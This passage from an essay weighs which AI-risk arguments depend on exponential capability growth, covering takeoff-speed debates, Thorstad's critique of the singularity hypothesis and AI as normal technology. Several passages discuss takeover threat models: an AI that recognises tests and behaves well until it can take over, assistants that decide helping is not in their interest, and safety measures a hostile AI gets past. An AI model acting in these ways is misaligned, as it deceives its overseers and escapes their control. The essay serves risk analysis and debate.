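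This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the slide as inevitable. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because the institutions people would use to resist are becoming less dependent on people. The dispute is about whether people will interrupt the process, not whether AI capability is growing exponentially.

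### A one-in-a-hundred chance

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to make the case for concern with as few assumptions as possible. He starts from the view that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and argues that reasonable uncertainty should then allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that people shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

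To see why 1% might be enough, suppose that superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction within five years or so would then be one in 1,000. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight million deaths on average.

A commenter called fergusq objects that the 1% figure has no support. Superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any particular decade should start far below 1%. Progress in language models doesn't raise that chance much, because they lack abilities that general intelligence needs. Early excitement about a technology is also weak evidence that it will arrive soon. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and it took another hundred years to build a general-purpose electronic one.

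Chappell replies that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that follows extraordinary progress and in which a fair number of experts think it may be close. Lovelace's contemporaries should also have thought rapid progress unusually likely, while being 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. This reply brings recent progress back into the argument, but as evidence for a small probability, and that progress need not have been exponential.

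Another commenter, David Mathers, offers a rough calculation that starts from a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, a figure Mathers admits is a guess. An even split gives each decade 2.5%. Cutting that to a fifth, to be cautious, still leaves 0.5%, which Mathers considers worth worrying about.

Forecasts also support a probability in the same range. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who gives their method only a 5% chance of being sound and uses their lowest figure still gets at least 1.75%. To stay below 1%, a skeptic has to be extremely confident that the forecasters are wrong, and fergusq is right that this confidence should depend on the forecasters' arguments and not on their reputations.

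Yarrow Bouchard, also commenting on the essay, objects that such small probabilities are unfalsifiable. If ten years pass without superintelligence, people who gave it a 2% chance and people who gave it 0.002% can all claim to have been right. This is a good reason not to treat the 1% as a measurement, but it counts equally against the lower number. People also have to decide what to do before the ten years are up.

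Chappell leaves one objection unanswered, about what to do. Even if the chance is 1%, fergusq argues, many companies, universities and governments already work on AI safety, and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Chappell replied only that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

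## What in the case for concern does depend on pace

Someone could accept all four premises of the bare argument and still think AI safety can wait. The premises imply that developers may be on course to build something very dangerous, but they don't establish how long people have to make it safe or how much warning they will get. Both may well depend on how fast AI improves.

### Dangerous but remote

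In July 2025, Brookings argued that the exponential growth behind the industry's confidence had stopped, but it still called building superhuman AI "extremely risky" until researchers get better at making AI pursue the goals people intend. Because it thought such systems were far off, it saw "plenty of time" to solve that problem and wanted researchers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

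Much of the evidence Brookings cited is now out of date. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Since then, OpenAI has announced an automated research intern, and METR has tentatively attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistance. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Their doubts about current approaches are little help in predicting when someone might find a better one.

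Even if superhuman AI is remote, there is plenty of time only if people can finish the safety work first.

### Thorstad's five reasons

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes a narrower claim, that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth may be too slow for that. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents therefore assume faster growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

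Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders offer only a few suggestive considerations. He adds that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If AI does a share p of some work s times as fast and can't speed up the rest, then

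overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI can speed up nine tenths of the work, doing that part ten times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast, and doing it 100 times as fast makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would be only ten times as fast.

There are physical limits too, since transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

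That last reason looked stronger in 2022, when Thorstad wrote that nobody had proposed a plausible measure of intelligence that kept growing exponentially. METR's time horizon now grows exponentially, but this is only a partial answer because intelligence probably isn't proportional to task length. Thorstad also asks why a machine that scored twice as high would be twice as good at designing its successor.

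The argument about ideas is harder to assess. In Bostrom's version of the feedback loop, the rate of improvement is research effort divided by difficulty. He assumes that effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, I, and that difficulty falls as 1/I, so the rate is proportional to I². He bases the assumption about difficulty on Moore's law, supposing that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research.

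This is a serious problem for Bostrom's assumption, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled 21 or 22 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. If effort had grown in proportion to capacity, it would have far outpaced the rising difficulty, and progress would have accelerated. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad must therefore also rely on the bottlenecks, or on the claim that better hardware makes machines only slightly better at research.

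If he is right, that defeats the arguments in which AI takes over AI research and leaves people far behind within months, such as the one in *AI 2027*. Steven Byrnes's worry about an undiscovered method would also be weaker, since it assumes a quick rise to superintelligence. Thorstad objects that Bostrom gives no evidence for a similar leap.

The basic argument for concern doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and says that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An AI that outdid the best people by a moderate margin and ran as thousands of copies would be superhuman without an explosion, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require one either.

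### Years to practise on weaker AI

Some people who take the danger seriously think a slower transition would greatly reduce it. One is the critic who disputed the claim in MIRI's *The Problem* that AI far outperforms people "very soon" after it can do a task at all. The critic puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, but thinks three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely as it would be with no such period. In that time, people could study such AI, use it for safety research and test ways to control it, and it would be much more obvious to everyone that AI is a big deal.

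The critic's argument depends on the difference between an AI's willingness to turn on people and its ability to win. The worst case is that AIs become willing and able at the same time. If they become willing long before they are able, researchers can catch weak ones plotting and find out which remedies work. If they become able long before they are willing, people will have very capable AIs that aren't hostile and can help with safety.

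How close together willingness and ability arrive depends on pace. Suppose they are 14 points apart on the ECI (an invented figure). At the recent rate of 14 points a year, people would have a year between the two. If AI research made progress three times as fast, they would have four months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that slower growth doesn't remove the hardest step. He compares developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn a lot from a small dragon, but one day they must rely on those lessons with a dragon that can burn the city down. That step is the same whether the dragon grew up in a day or in ten years.

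Yudkowsky also gives an example to explain why he expects the lessons to fail. In it, two dozen things change between AI that can't defeat people and AI that can. People notice 12 of them early and anticipate another six, but the last six take them by surprise. Two thirds of their safety measures still work after these surprises and the rest fail, which he thinks is enough to kill everyone.

Someone else objected that two thirds might be plenty. That depends on whether the measures back each other up. If six measures each have a two-thirds chance of working and all six have to work, the chance of success is 9%. If only one has to work, it is 99.9%. But the second figure assumes that the measures fail independently, which is doubtful if a hostile AI is looking for a way past all of them.

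Yudkowsky is right that even a slow transition ends with an untested step. As the critic replies, this doesn't show that the step will probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. But AI is a harder case than most machines because it might recognize a test and behave well only until it has a real chance to take over. More time would help most if researchers could use it to find out whether their AIs do this.

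### MacAskill's objection to the book

The philosopher William MacAskill criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on similar grounds. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill says the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He thinks people can start with an AI slightly below human level, use it to help make the next one safe, and continue from there, so they won't have to make a superintelligence safe in one step.

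Such a chain can also fail. If there are ten handovers and each has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only about 60%. The chain becomes much safer if people have time to notice a bad handover and reverse it.

MacAskill's best guess is that once AI has fully automated AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Even so, he puts the risk from AI at only about 1–10%. He favors many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the explosion.

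Bensinger replies that slow progress helps about as much as giving alchemists ten years to make gold instead of one. He describes a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. The army still eventually grows large enough to succeed, and the general's behavior before then is poor evidence of what he will do afterwards. Bensinger also points out that the book's disaster story does not rely on an intelligence explosion, since its AI stalls at around human level.

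He doubts that AI assistants would help much with safety either. They might be as stumped as people are, or confidently wrong. Any assistant clever enough to solve the problem might also see that helping is not in its interest.

The alchemy comparison assumes what Bensinger needs to prove. No alchemist could have made gold by chemistry, however long they had, whereas the dispute is about whether time would help with AI. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that current safety work, if it is insufficient rather than irrelevant, will stay insufficient even with extra time and help from AI. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, also thinks gradual progress gives people a fairly strong reason to hope. In a comment quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says the book doesn't address this argument adequately.

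Bensinger is more convincing about how companies behave. He says they drop safety commitments that become inconvenient and patch each problem just well enough to carry on. Extra years help little if developers spend them racing each other. MacAskill would partly agree, since he wants people to be able to slow AI development. He also objects that Bensinger misread him as wanting a race.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

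Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times the usual 3%. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom uses "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, so most of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate by Bostrom's definition.

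Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. If it is worth raising a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could make enormous profits. So on the gradual path he expects, AI has a larger impact sooner than on a sudden one, and people face the dangerous systems in a world that AI has already transformed.

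Yudkowsky thinks "sooner" is misleading because it means sooner relative to when superintelligence becomes possible. People who expect a gradual path usually think that will happen later, so they may expect smaller effects in the next few years than he does.

Yudkowsky also denies that a slightly worse AI would have only slightly smaller effects. He compares humans with chimpanzees, and points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, while developers will try to make every AI useful. Yudkowsky still thinks the human case shows that a small change in design can make a system far more general.

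Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI out of most of the economy until the end. In his main scenario, growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

The evidence since 2021 partly supports each of them. METR's horizons and the ECI have risen fairly smoothly, as Christiano would expect. But AI now does tasks that take people a work week, while world output is still growing by only a few percent a year. If AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, there is no time left for world output to double over four years first. Output could still meet Christiano's definition, but only if its growth sped up slowly after such AI arrived.

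Neither man is certain about the pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. According to Bensinger, Christiano said in 2022 that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he then lost the bet.

That change would have only a modest effect on the overall risk. If a takeover is 60% likely after a fast takeoff and 20% likely after a slow one, in line with the critic's factor of three, the overall risk is 33% with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff and 40% with an even chance. So if one person puts the risk at 5% and another at 90%, they must disagree about much more than pace.

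Pace has a larger effect on what people should do. According to one essay's title, *takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* on AI risk. If progress is abrupt, people who already worry about AI will do most of the safety research. If it is gradual, many of the same problems will appear first in ordinary products, where companies have their own reasons to fix them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff but focus today's research on a fast one, because far less safety work will happen if takeoff is fast.

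A slower transition doesn't necessarily require slower progress now. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it may be worth giving up some time beforehand. MacAskill leans toward this view, though he says he keeps changing his mind. He thinks faster progress today might start the intelligence explosion while chips are still scarce enough to slow it. If he is wrong about the chips, people would lose time before the explosion without gaining any during it.

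Slow progress has its own problems. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* notes that AI would cause large economic and social changes well before it became superhuman. It still concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well than a fast one.

### Powerful AI that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than how fast people put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, and they mean this to hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". If they are right, exponential growth in capability would not be enough to make AI dangerous.

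Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are hard to check for safety. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

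The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital arranging it, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The two sides are partly counting different things. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but note that this use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI but still makes the decision.

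The reply is much stronger when applied to AI companies. They don't need a hospital's approval to use their newest models for their own research, and they already do so. If AI's danger comes from what happens inside those companies, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Slow adoption offers more protection against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence only as AI replaces them throughout the economy.

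Narayanan and Kapoor have a further argument, which applies inside AI companies too. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their view, chance limits performance in such tasks, and people are already close to the limit. An AI that was no better than people at either task would find it harder to take over. The AI Futures Project accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to put them at the human level. Human forecasting has kept improving, first when researchers identified superforecasters and later with better ways to combine many people's forecasts. People were therefore probably not at the limit before these improvements, though the remaining room for improvement could still be small.

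### Which claims need exponential growth

The claims that people make about superhuman AI depend on exponential growth to very different degrees.

| Claim | Role of exponential growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is dangerous | Independent | The danger comes from what such an AI could do and what it would aim for, however long it took to build. |
| It is likely this decade | Strengthened | Fast recent growth is the main evidence, but a steady climb or a sudden breakthrough could also get there in time. |
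| It deserves priority now | Strengthened | Faster growth leaves less time to prepare, but slow preparation or a small chance of disaster could also justify starting now. |
| There will be no time to correct errors | Strengthened if the doubling time is short | A sudden jump would leave no time either, while slow exponential growth could leave years. |
| An intelligence explosion will occur | Needs it, and usually something faster | Progress has to keep accelerating once AI does the research, whatever the curve looked like before. |
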